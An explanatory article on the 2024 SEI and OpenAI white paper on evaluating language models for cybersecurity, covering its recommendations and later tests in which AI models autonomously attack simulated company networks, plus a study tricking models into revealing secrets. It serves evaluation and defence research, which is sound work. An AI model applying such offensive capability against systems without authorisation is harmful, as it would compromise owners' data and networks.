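# The SEI and OpenAI White Paper "Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks" (2024)

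## What the white paper says and why it was written

*Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks* is a white paper on how to measure what large language models can do in computer security. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in response to a prompt. Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Samuel Perl of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, wrote the paper with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The SEI dates the paper to 20 February 2024 and announced it in a news article the next day.

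The SEI studies software engineering, cybersecurity and AI engineering, and has worked with the US Department of Defense, other government agencies and private companies since 1984. Its three authors work in the CERT Division, the institute's cybersecurity arm, where Gennari leads an engineering team, Lau researches AI security and Perl is a senior analyst. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models for Cybersecurity*, OpenAI approached the SEI in 2023 because it wanted to better understand the safety of the models behind its products, and Parish and Sastry brought first-hand knowledge of LLMs in security and of the related policy. OpenAI therefore helped write advice on tests that would be used on its own models. It could benefit from a high score, which would help sell a model to defenders, or from a low one, which would reassure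 people worried about attackers.

The authors also wrote a summary for the SEI's blog, most of which OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reproduces. The summary starts with questions people were asking at the time: whether a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, could write novel malware; whether LLMs would become critical to large-scale attacks; and whether security experts could trust the information they got from one. The authors pointed to WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots aimed at criminals, as evidence that people were already using LLMs to help with intrusions. Defenders were interested too, because much of their work is laborious and involves a lot of data.

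### Judging a model by its exam results

The white paper argues that people were trying to answer these questions with the wrong kind of evidence. According to Carnegie Mellon University, discussion of what LLMs could do in any profession tended to focus on their answers to standard exam questions. Its example is a preliminary study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier and weaker OpenAI model, "aced" a common exam in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

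Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, collected 6,137 multiple-choice questions from 1,149 professional exams, most of them practice versions of certification tests. They told each model that it was an expert in the subject, asked it to answer with a letter, and counted anything above 70% as a pass. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% on the questions for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP), a well-regarded qualification for penetration testers. The collection averages just over five questions per exam, so a perfect score may reflect only a few correct answers.

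GPT-3.5 Turbo did none of the tasks that the real OSCP exam requires. Under the current rules, OffSec, the company that runs the exam, gives candidates 23 hours and 45 minutes on a simulated network with six vulnerable machines. Candidates have to break into the machines, gain administrator access, and retrieve the contents of files that prove they did so. They then have another 24 hours to submit a report that a competent reader could follow to repeat every attack. Passing requires 70 points out of 100.

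Noever and Ciolino warned that multiple-choice tests may not capture the ability to apply knowledge in real situations, that a model may have seen the same questions in training, and that small changes of wording can change its answers. But in their abstract they reported that the model scored 100% on the exam itself, without mentioning that the score came from practice questions. Carnegie Mellon, the SEI's parent university, repeated the claim in much the same form. If anything, the use of practice questions makes the white paper's case stronger than Carnegie Mellon presented it.

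A score like that suggests that the model can recall many facts about hacking, but it is little help to the head of a security team who must decide whether to let the model sort through alerts, review code or write the first draft of an incident report, and judge what might go wrong if it did. Gennari described two steps, working out how best to use an LLM for a task and then assessing the risk of that use, and said that both are hard to do from answers to fact-based questions. The score is also little help with the question about malware, because a model that knows the name and default settings of an attack tool may still be unable to write a program that gets past a working defence.

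"Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks" recommends that evaluators prefer tests of practical and applied knowledge to general fact-based tests, according to the summary that OODA Loop reproduces, though it does not reject factual tests. Without practical tests, it argues, decision makers lack the information to weigh the opportunities against the risks.

### Three levels of knowledge

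The proposed remedy is to test an LLM on the kinds of knowledge one would test in a human security operator. Carnegie Mellon University lists three kinds. Theoretical knowledge is foundational, textbook information. Practical knowledge is the ability to solve self-contained security problems. Applied knowledge is the ability to achieve higher-level objectives in open-ended situations.

One example is SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it as part of the query.

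A theoretical question might be which of four measures best prevents this. The answer is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. Many web pages give that answer, so a model trained on them can choose it without reading any code.

In the practical version, the solver gets a thirty-line login program with one flaw and must write either an input that logs in without a password or a corrected program. This requires reading the code, finding the line that joins the username to the query, and writing something that works. The problem is still well defined, because the whole program fits on a page, the solver knows it has a flaw, and an examiner can run the answer to check it.

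In the applied version, the tester gets the address of an unfamiliar web application, permission to attack it, and a few days to find out whether an outsider could read the owner's customer records. The tester doesn't know whether the application has an SQL injection flaw, or any flaw at all. The login form may be secure, and the weak spot may be an old export page that only staff can reach. The tester would then need a staff account first, and getting one may not involve SQL. The tester must decide what to try first, when to drop a lead that has taken a whole day, and whether to run a scan that might crash the service. Finally, the tester must write a report for an owner who cannot fix everything at once.

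Perl had this sort of thing in mind when he granted that an LLM might know a lot but asked whether it could use that knowledge in the right order and weigh one option against another. The practical problem leaves the solver few such choices because the test writer has already made them. The blog post *LLMs for cybersecurity* singles out the distinction between practical and applied knowledge as the important one because it should show whether a model can solve problems beyond artificial textbook scenarios.

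Much of the testing that AI companies now report is roughly at the practical level. A typical format is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that its models' scores on such challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. GPT-3.5 Turbo's exam result is therefore long out of date as a guide to what models can do, though it is still a good example of how not to measure their abilities.

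### The fourteen recommendations

"Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks" sorts its advice into four groups, roughly in the order an evaluator would work. The list below condenses the paper's wording, as given in OODA Loop's summary, and is numbered continuously across the groups.

On defining the real-world task:

1. Start from how people do the task, and write down the steps.
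2. Treat existing datasets with caution.
3. Fit the task to the intended use, which may be a model working alone or a model working with a person.

On representing the task appropriately:

4. Choose a scope that does not shrink the real task to a narrow part of it.
5. Build the infrastructure that the test needs.
6. Allow the model the aids that people have in real work, where that is appropriate.
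7. Leave out the concessions of human exams, where they hide real-world complexity.

On making the evaluation robust:

8. Use preregistration, which means fixing the grading method and analysis before seeing any results.
9. Apply realistic perturbations, which are changes to a task's wording, order or names that leave its substance the same.
10. Beware of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data.

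On framing the results:

11. Avoid claims that go beyond the task tested.
12. Estimate both best-case and worst-case performance.
13. Watch for bias from the choice of models.
14. Make clear whether the evaluation concerns capability or risk.

Half of the recommendations deal with choosing and building the task, as one would expect given the complaint about exams, since careful statistics cannot make a vocabulary quiz measure skill at penetration testing. Much of the rest is good practice in any experimental field, and evaluators of medical or legal models could adopt it with few changes. As summarised in the white paper, the recommendations are advice on method and set no pass mark or level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous. Following them takes a good deal of judgement. For example, evaluators must decide what "where appropriate" means in the sixth and seventh.

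In the Carnegie Mellon University article, Lau urged people to stop evaluating the model by itself and instead evaluate the larger system that contains it, or how much the model changes a person's abilities. This fits the SEI authors' expectation that LLMs would mostly support human operators. It also gives evaluators more work, because the same model can be part of many systems and can help some people more than others.

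### What the authors could not yet do

Gennari and his co-authors acknowledged that this advice was hard to follow in early 2024. The first difficulty was deciding what to test. Cybersecurity covers many jobs that have little in common. Gennari's examples were attacking a system, doing forensics (working out after the event what an intruder did) and evaluating a log file. Each needs its own carefully designed evaluation. A single "cybersecurity score" would have to average over all of them, and it is not obvious what that average would measure.

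Carnegie Mellon University speaks of thousands or even millions of test questions. Its stated reason, that LLMs need so many to mimic the human mind's "gift for semantic accuracy", is hard to follow, but a larger test does give a more precise result. Suppose that a model truly succeeds at half of all tasks of some kind. A test of 50 independent tasks will estimate that rate with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and a test of 1,000 will reduce the margin to about 3. Asking each question in several wordings, as the ninth recommendation implies, multiplies the count again. Millions still seems like a lot, since a few thousand good questions would answer most of what a buyer or regulator is likely to ask about one kind of task.

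Automation could supply that volume for theoretical knowledge, and several teams were already using language models to write exam questions from textbooks and technical documents. Nobody could yet do the same for practical and applied knowledge. Each item at those levels needs a working program or network with a believable weakness, and someone has to check that the weakness exists and that there is no easier way in.

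The tools for letting a model act were missing too. An LLM by itself only produces text. To attack or defend anything, it needs software that runs each command it writes on an isolated machine and returns the output so that it can choose its next step, perhaps hundreds of times over. Carnegie Mellon's article says that the tooling to let an LLM interact with an executable system, and to generate enough scenarios for it, did not exist. That gap has since narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute later released Inspect Cyber, a tool for building and running such tests, after finding that teams were often rewriting extensive setup code for each new benchmark.

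The last open problem was grading. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but according to the white paper, practical and applied work would need new rubrics of correctness. In the OSCP exam, which human examiners mark, OffSec awards points for stages, such as ten for getting into a stand-alone machine and ten more for gaining full control of it. A script could check the proof files, but the candidate's written report also counts, and poor documentation can lose the candidate every point for a target. OffSec allows itself up to ten business days to return a candidate's result. An evaluator testing several models on a few thousand tasks, with repeated attempts at each, could not mark the work that way.

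## Whether simplified tests predict real security work

Evaluators simplify security work mainly so that a computer can score the result. Automatic scoring requires a known correct answer, which a penetration test of a real company doesn't have. Seven of the white paper's fourteen recommendations deal with what evaluators lose by turning a job into a test and how much they can infer about the job from the score.

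### How a job shrinks into a test

The paper's first recommendation is to write down the steps people take to do a task. Doing this for the SQL injection example would show that the thirty-line login puzzle covers little of a tester's work on an unfamiliar web application. The fourth recommendation is therefore not to let a narrow subtask stand for the whole task. According to the summary in OODA Loop, subtasks are easier to represent and measure, but performance on them does not always correlate with performance on the larger task.

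One reason simplified tests can fail to predict real security work is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. It will complete the whole attack about 19% of the time. A model with a 98% chance at each step will complete it about 52% of the time, although the two would score nearly the same on a test of single steps. Real attacks are easier to complete than this calculation implies, since an attacker can retry a failed step or find a way around it. But a test of single steps also leaves out the work of deciding what the next step should be.

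The second recommendation is to treat existing datasets with caution. Evaluators had mostly reused them, and this influenced which tasks they tested and how good the tasks were. Exam questions are plentiful because people sit exams, but nobody publishes as many records of what analysts do on shift. The same caution applies to the systems that researchers let models attack. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers on LLM-driven attacks and noted that the quality of such research depends heavily on the testbed and on what the researchers measure.

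The sixth recommendation is to give the model the aids that people have at work, such as scanners, documentation and notes. The model can use real tools only if the evaluator builds the infrastructure for them, which is the fifth recommendation. The seventh is to remove help that people get only in exams. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. Even the hands-on OSCP exam tells candidates that all six machines are vulnerable, while testers in real work have no such guarantee.

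The eleventh recommendation is about the conclusions an evaluator draws from a test. Its example is a model that does well at finding vulnerabilities in a single function, a short named piece of a program. This does not show that the model is good at finding them in a live web application, where it may not be able to see the source code. It would have to work out what the program does from the outside, and nobody would have pointed it to the faulty part.

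*SECURE* (2024), an early benchmark that cites the white paper, shows how hard it was to follow this advice. Researchers, most of them at Rochester Institute of Technology, built it because they thought existing benchmarks neglected the practical side of security work. Its six datasets cover industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power plants. They test whether a model can extract, understand and reason about information from standard industry sources. These tasks are closer to an adviser's job than a vocabulary quiz is, but they still don't give the model a system to attack or defend.

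### What easy tests are good for

Exam-style and CTF tests are more useful than GPT-3.5 Turbo's perfect score might suggest. They cost little, can be repeated by others and graded automatically, and put every model on the same scale. Low scores are also informative, because a model that doesn't know what a firewall setting does will probably not configure the firewall well, and a buyer can find that out without building anything.

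In *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) used exam questions to find the limits of models' knowledge. They collected 437 multiple-choice questions from websites where people share professional certification material. The questions cover Cisco networking, Fortinet security products, general security for industrial systems, and ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for such systems. They removed duplicates and questions with images, checked every answer key by hand, and gave credit only when a model chose all the correct options and no others. They took 80%, a typical pass mark, as the human standard.

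The leading models passed the Cisco questions. On the Fortinet product questions, which concern configuration and management, the best score was 62.4%. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the questions on the formal standards. It answered 43 of 53 correctly (81%), and one more mistake would have meant a fail. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse. A pass in general security is therefore weak evidence even of a model's knowledge of related facts. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to share questions they find difficult or surprising, and that the collection has too few scenarios and practical configuration tasks. The white paper describes the same problem in existing datasets.

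Multiple-choice tests can get closer to real work than this. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests two important jobs in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks and respond to them. The team ran malicious programs on an isolated Windows machine, gave models the resulting logs and asked 609 questions about them. Another 588 questions covered 45 reports on attackers and their methods. Language models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked every one.

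Models got 15–28% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the others completely right. Guessing would have scored below 2% on either set, because a question could have several right answers and a model had to find them all. The tests did not include GPT-5 or Claude 4, so the scores are out of date. But they show that a multiple-choice test can be hard if the questions require a model to work through a long, messy log.

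Deason and colleagues say that they gave up some realism for repeatability, and that a *CyberSOCEval* score should not be read as a prediction of accuracy in any particular organisation. They offer it as a guide to which of two models reasons better about security. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* is harsher, arguing that benchmarks of narrow tasks, including those from Microsoft and Meta, poorly reflect defenders' work, which is continuous, collaborative and often interrupted. SentinelOne sells security products, so it has an interest in what buyers think of such tests, but it seems right on this point, since *CyberSOCEval* does not test decisions such as which alert to open first or whether to take a server offline.

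At Amazon, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge with practice more directly in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They tested Nova Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on a collection of public security questions and forty public CTF tasks. Nova Premier did clearly better than Nova Pro on the questions but not consistently better on the CTF tasks. In one puzzle about a partly missing encryption key, it correctly described how to rebuild the key but never did the calculation.

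This is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can gain knowledge without gaining practical skill. In another task, Nova Premier had planned a suitable attack when Amazon's content filters stopped it from writing the code. Krishna and colleagues suspect that safety training also held it back elsewhere. With forty tasks, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Krishna and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the model's greater knowledge had not made it more capable of real-world attacks. The white paper warns about this kind of overgeneralisation, though here it makes the model look less dangerous rather than more capable.

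### Whole attacks on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since built much of the tooling that Carnegie Mellon University described as missing in 2024, including cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack. AISI explained in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. It wanted the ranges for this reason.

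"The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts inside the network without any passwords and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each one it reaches, so evaluators can compare models even when none of them finishes. The model also gets Kali Linux, an operating system that includes penetration testing tools, which are the kind of aid the sixth recommendation describes. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

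Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones". In AISI's April 2026 tests, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the "Cooling Tower" network and did not finish. AISI noted that this did not show the model to be bad at attacking industrial equipment. This restraint is in line with the white paper's eleventh recommendation.

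Models improved quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, though AISI later put the count at 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

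Both ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network. They have no defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. A real intruder has to avoid detection, or at least act quickly. The experts who built the ranges also planted the vulnerabilities, so a successful attack is always possible. For these reasons, AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

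AISI removed some of these simplifications in a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The range simulates a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and protective software on its machines (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI told the models to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research domain and left them to work out how.

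GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. To get through the protected services, the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

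Zero Energy still leaves a good deal out. AISI had to switch off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it did not work well on the simulated machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which made the attack somewhat easier than AISI intended. The network also has no cloud login service, real users or forgotten old systems. The lack of old systems may have made the range harder than a typical company's network, since neglected machines often give an intruder a way in. The most serious omission is probably that Zero Energy had no people or AI system defending it. Fifteen hours would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice an intruder and cut off access.

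### A test on a real platform

AISI also tried models on a staging copy of its own cloud research platform, a system that nobody had built as a test. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, in which AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses. The copy contained no real data but had the same defences and monitoring as the live system. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data.

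The staff used three methods: a coding agent reviewed the source code, a model probed the running system by itself, and a security researcher steered a model and approved each action. The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical". Many of these were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers could tell which, so the code review took the most human time.

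Both of the other methods uncovered a real flaw that AISI had not known about. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other users' data without those users doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in usage fees. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is good evidence for the white paper's warning about code and live systems. A model reading the code could point to many apparent flaws, but only work on the running platform showed which of them mattered. The exercise also gave some evidence about detection, which "The Last Ones" could not. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

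But it would be hard to turn an exercise like this into a benchmark. Nobody knows how many flaws the models missed, so nobody can calculate what share they found. AISI also fixed the flaws it found, so another organisation could copy the method but not reproduce the result. Tests that more closely resemble real work tend to be harder to score and repeat.

### How closely small tasks track whole attacks

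AISI tests many of the same models on both small tasks and ranges, so its results are the best available check on whether performance on the small tasks predicts performance on the ranges. The small tasks are self-contained problems in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The percentages below are for the expert-level tasks, as Digital Watch reports them.

| Model | Expert-level small tasks | Completions of "The Last Ones" |
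|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | none reported |

The small tasks rank the models in broadly the right order, with the two strongest well ahead on both measures. They do not separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview, whose scores are within the margin of error according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The range, with ten attempts per model, does not clearly separate them either. We should also expect some agreement between the two measures because newer models tend to be better at everything.

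Comparing models that score alike on small tasks is a stricter test of whether those tasks predict performance on a whole attack. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two Chinese models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 small tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the small tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. In both cases, the small tasks overstated the model's ability to carry out a whole attack.

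AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the small-task scores because it has so few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. Either way, someone relying on the small tasks alone would have overestimated the model.

Small tasks are also becoming too easy for the best models. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest small tasks on every attempt, even with a tight token budget, but finished "The Last Ones" only six times in ten. A test that the best models always pass cannot show which of them would do better on something harder. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives this as a reason for moving to scenarios, arguing that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and how their steps depend on each other.

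Good results on cyber ranges can also fail to carry over to better-protected networks. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that had looked like the realistic test in April. It then failed every run on Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted way in.

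## Whether the scores can be trusted

Even a realistic test can give a misleading score. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range are good evidence that the network was too hard for it only if there were enough runs and each was long enough. Five of the white paper's recommendations are about conditions like these.

### Fixing the rules before the test

Preregistration, the eighth recommendation, stops an evaluator from picking a scoring rule after seeing which one gives the preferred result. OODA Loop's one sentence on it advises considering ahead of time how to grade the task. A multiple-choice quiz hardly needs this, because it has an answer key. But a model might break into three of four machines and never retrieve the file it was sent for. Someone selling the model to defenders could score that as 75%, and someone reassuring a regulator could score it as a failure.

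To prevent this, the evaluator writes down the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget and the rule for partial credit, and dates or publishes the document before the first run. The evaluator should also list which kinds of runs will be excluded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs on Zero Energy, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Its success rate is 92% if the twelfth run counts as a failure and 100% if it is excluded. The difference hardly matters for a model that nearly always succeeds, but a few exclusions could change the conclusion for one that succeeds half the time.

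### Rewritten tasks and remembered answers

The ninth recommendation is to apply realistic perturbations. The white paper warns that changes in wording, order or names that would hardly affect a person can dramatically shift an LLM's performance. A score on one version of a task may therefore depend on how that version happens to be phrased. Evaluators can address this by writing several versions with the same solution, checking that the solution still works on each, and reporting how much the scores differ.

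Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, did this for 16 Python CTF tasks from two public collections. Their software made 23 altered versions of each task and ran the known solution to confirm that it still worked. Some versions had new names for every variable and function. Others contained useless code or irrelevant comments, or had gone through an obfuscator, a program that makes code hard to read. Each of 13 configurations of nine models tried every version five times, which gave 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

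The models solved 98.0% of the original tasks and 97.3% of the renamed ones. Comments lowered the success rate by one percentage point and useless loops by about ten. When the software combined loops, conditions, functions and comments, the rate fell to 64.0%, and obfuscation alone lowered it to 28.4%.

The renaming result suggests that the white paper's concern about names no longer applies to strong models reading code, though Honarvar and colleagues did not vary the wording of the instructions. The larger drops are harder to interpret. A person would also slow down when reading a program padded with junk, so these are not quite the perturbations the white paper was concerned with. Also, 97.9% of the failures came from models hitting the 200,000-token limit, and only 1.1% came from wrong flags, so the models may have solved many of these versions with a higher limit.

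The tenth recommendation is to beware of contamination. LLMs train on vulnerability news, public catalogues of known flaws, and code and discussions about security. A model that has read someone's solution to a public CTF task may repeat it without working anything out, and its score then measures memory. Rewriting the task is only a partial defence, since every version keeps the same method of attack. Writing new tasks and keeping them private is safer, as is using flaws that became public after the model's training ended. If a test has both older and newer items, the evaluator can compare the scores on each. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests contamination, unless those items are harder.

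### Nine pitfalls in published research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how often errors like these occur in published work. They presented the study, *Chasing Shadows*, at the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in February 2026. The team searched the 2023 and 2024 proceedings of eight leading conferences, four on security and four on software engineering, for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt". From more than 1,000 candidates, they kept the 72 security papers in which an LLM was essential to the work. Each paper had two reviewers, from a pool of 15, who read it independently and then settled their differences by discussion.

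| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers with it present | Partly or probably present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 53 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Test data may be in the training data | 15 | 32 |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings to models they didn't test | 14 | 20 |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model and loses its end | 14 | 10 |
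| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or inadequate prompt | 13 | 10 |
| Model collapse | The model trains on text that LLMs wrote | 10 | not given |
| Label inaccuracy | An LLM labels the data and nobody checks | 8 | 7 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on irrelevant features | 4 | 18 |
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks internet training data for tampering | 3 | 17 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. These findings are less serious than they sound. The most common pitfall was not giving the exact version of a model, which makes a result hard to reproduce but doesn't make it wrong. The reviewers also marked data leakage as "likely" in 27 papers because the test data had been online before the model's training ended, without direct evidence that the model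 had trained on it. In addition, 38 of the papers are about the security or safety of LLMs themselves, while the white paper is about using LLMs for security work.

The case studies are more useful for judging how much these errors can affect results. In one, the team made 1,000 attempts to trick each model into revealing a secret. They succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. If a paper lists only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version was tested. The team also tested how well three models identify hateful posts, and accuracy ranged from 77% to 89%. They describe all three as versions of GPT-4, but this comparison is less convincing because one is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released as a separate model.

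Evertz and colleagues trained a small model to spot vulnerable code and deliberately leaked some of the test questions into its training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. They then checked seven widely used models for real leakage by giving them the first half of each of 100 functions and 100 programmers' notes from a public collection of real vulnerabilities. No model completed any of them, even approximately. This is evidence against leakage from that collection, but a model could have learned that a piece of code is vulnerable without being able to recite it.

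In a third study, about 49% of the vulnerable functions in three datasets were longer than 512 tokens. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could not process more than 512 tokens, so the vulnerability might be in a part of the function the model never received. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so this pitfall should now be rarer. The fourth study found that a code-writing model became less stable over ten rounds of training on its own output, which matters more for training models than for testing them.

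The white paper's thirteenth recommendation, to be careful about bias from the choice of models, addresses a problem similar to the surrogate fallacy. An evaluator who tests only a cheap or old model may draw conclusions about LLMs in general. Someone who had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy might have decided that hardened networks were beyond current AI, although GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The white paper recommends testing a variety of contemporary models or qualifying the claim. But varied models can be hard to compare. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evaluations for often drawing conclusions from models that are not meaningfully comparable. If two models differ in size, training data and safety training, a gap between their scores doesn't show which difference caused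 it.

None of the fourteen recommendations, as summarised, covers recording the exact model version. This seems a real omission, because many papers failed to record it and doing so takes little effort.

### Running out of tokens

The twelfth recommendation is to estimate both best-case and worst-case performance. An LLM's score can vary widely with the prompt and with how much computation the model uses, for example to write out its reasoning before it answers. An evaluator who reports results from only one setting may mistake its effect for the limit of the model's ability. Evaluators can avoid this by running the same tasks with several prompts and token budgets and reporting the range of scores.

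Token budgets have become especially important for models that work through a task in many steps. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but requires 25 times as many additional tokens.

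AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens a model needs for a task with the time a skilled person would take. It covers 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week of work would take billions. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary a lot around this trend.

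A fixed token budget can make a capable model look incapable because it cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 20-hour range "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million limit that AISI used for its earlier estimates of progress, no model would have finished, and the evaluator could not have told whether a model lacked the skill or had run out of tokens.

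The token limit also affects estimates of how long a task models can complete. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Tests with a low token limit therefore underestimate both each model's ability and the progress between generations.

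These findings make the models' results on rewritten CTF tasks look less bad. Honarvar and colleagues allowed 200,000 tokens, a 250th of AISI's larger budget. That was ample for the original tasks, but the rewriting made models do much more work, and they called nearly twice as many tools when the software combined several kinds of junk code.

More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. Irregular, AISI's partner in the earlier experiments, suggests measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten attempts at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. As the token budget grows, this figure should fall while the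 extra tokens turn failures into successes, then rise once they only prolong runs that still fail. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, so a much smaller limit is hard to justify by cost alone.

All of this concerns the best case. A company that wants a model to defend its network also needs to know how badly the model does with a vague prompt or on an unlucky run, and the budget experiments provide much less information about that.

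### How many attempts are enough

The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It is tempting to say that the success rate doubled. But ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck, and a 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for each true rate. For an observed rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

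(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

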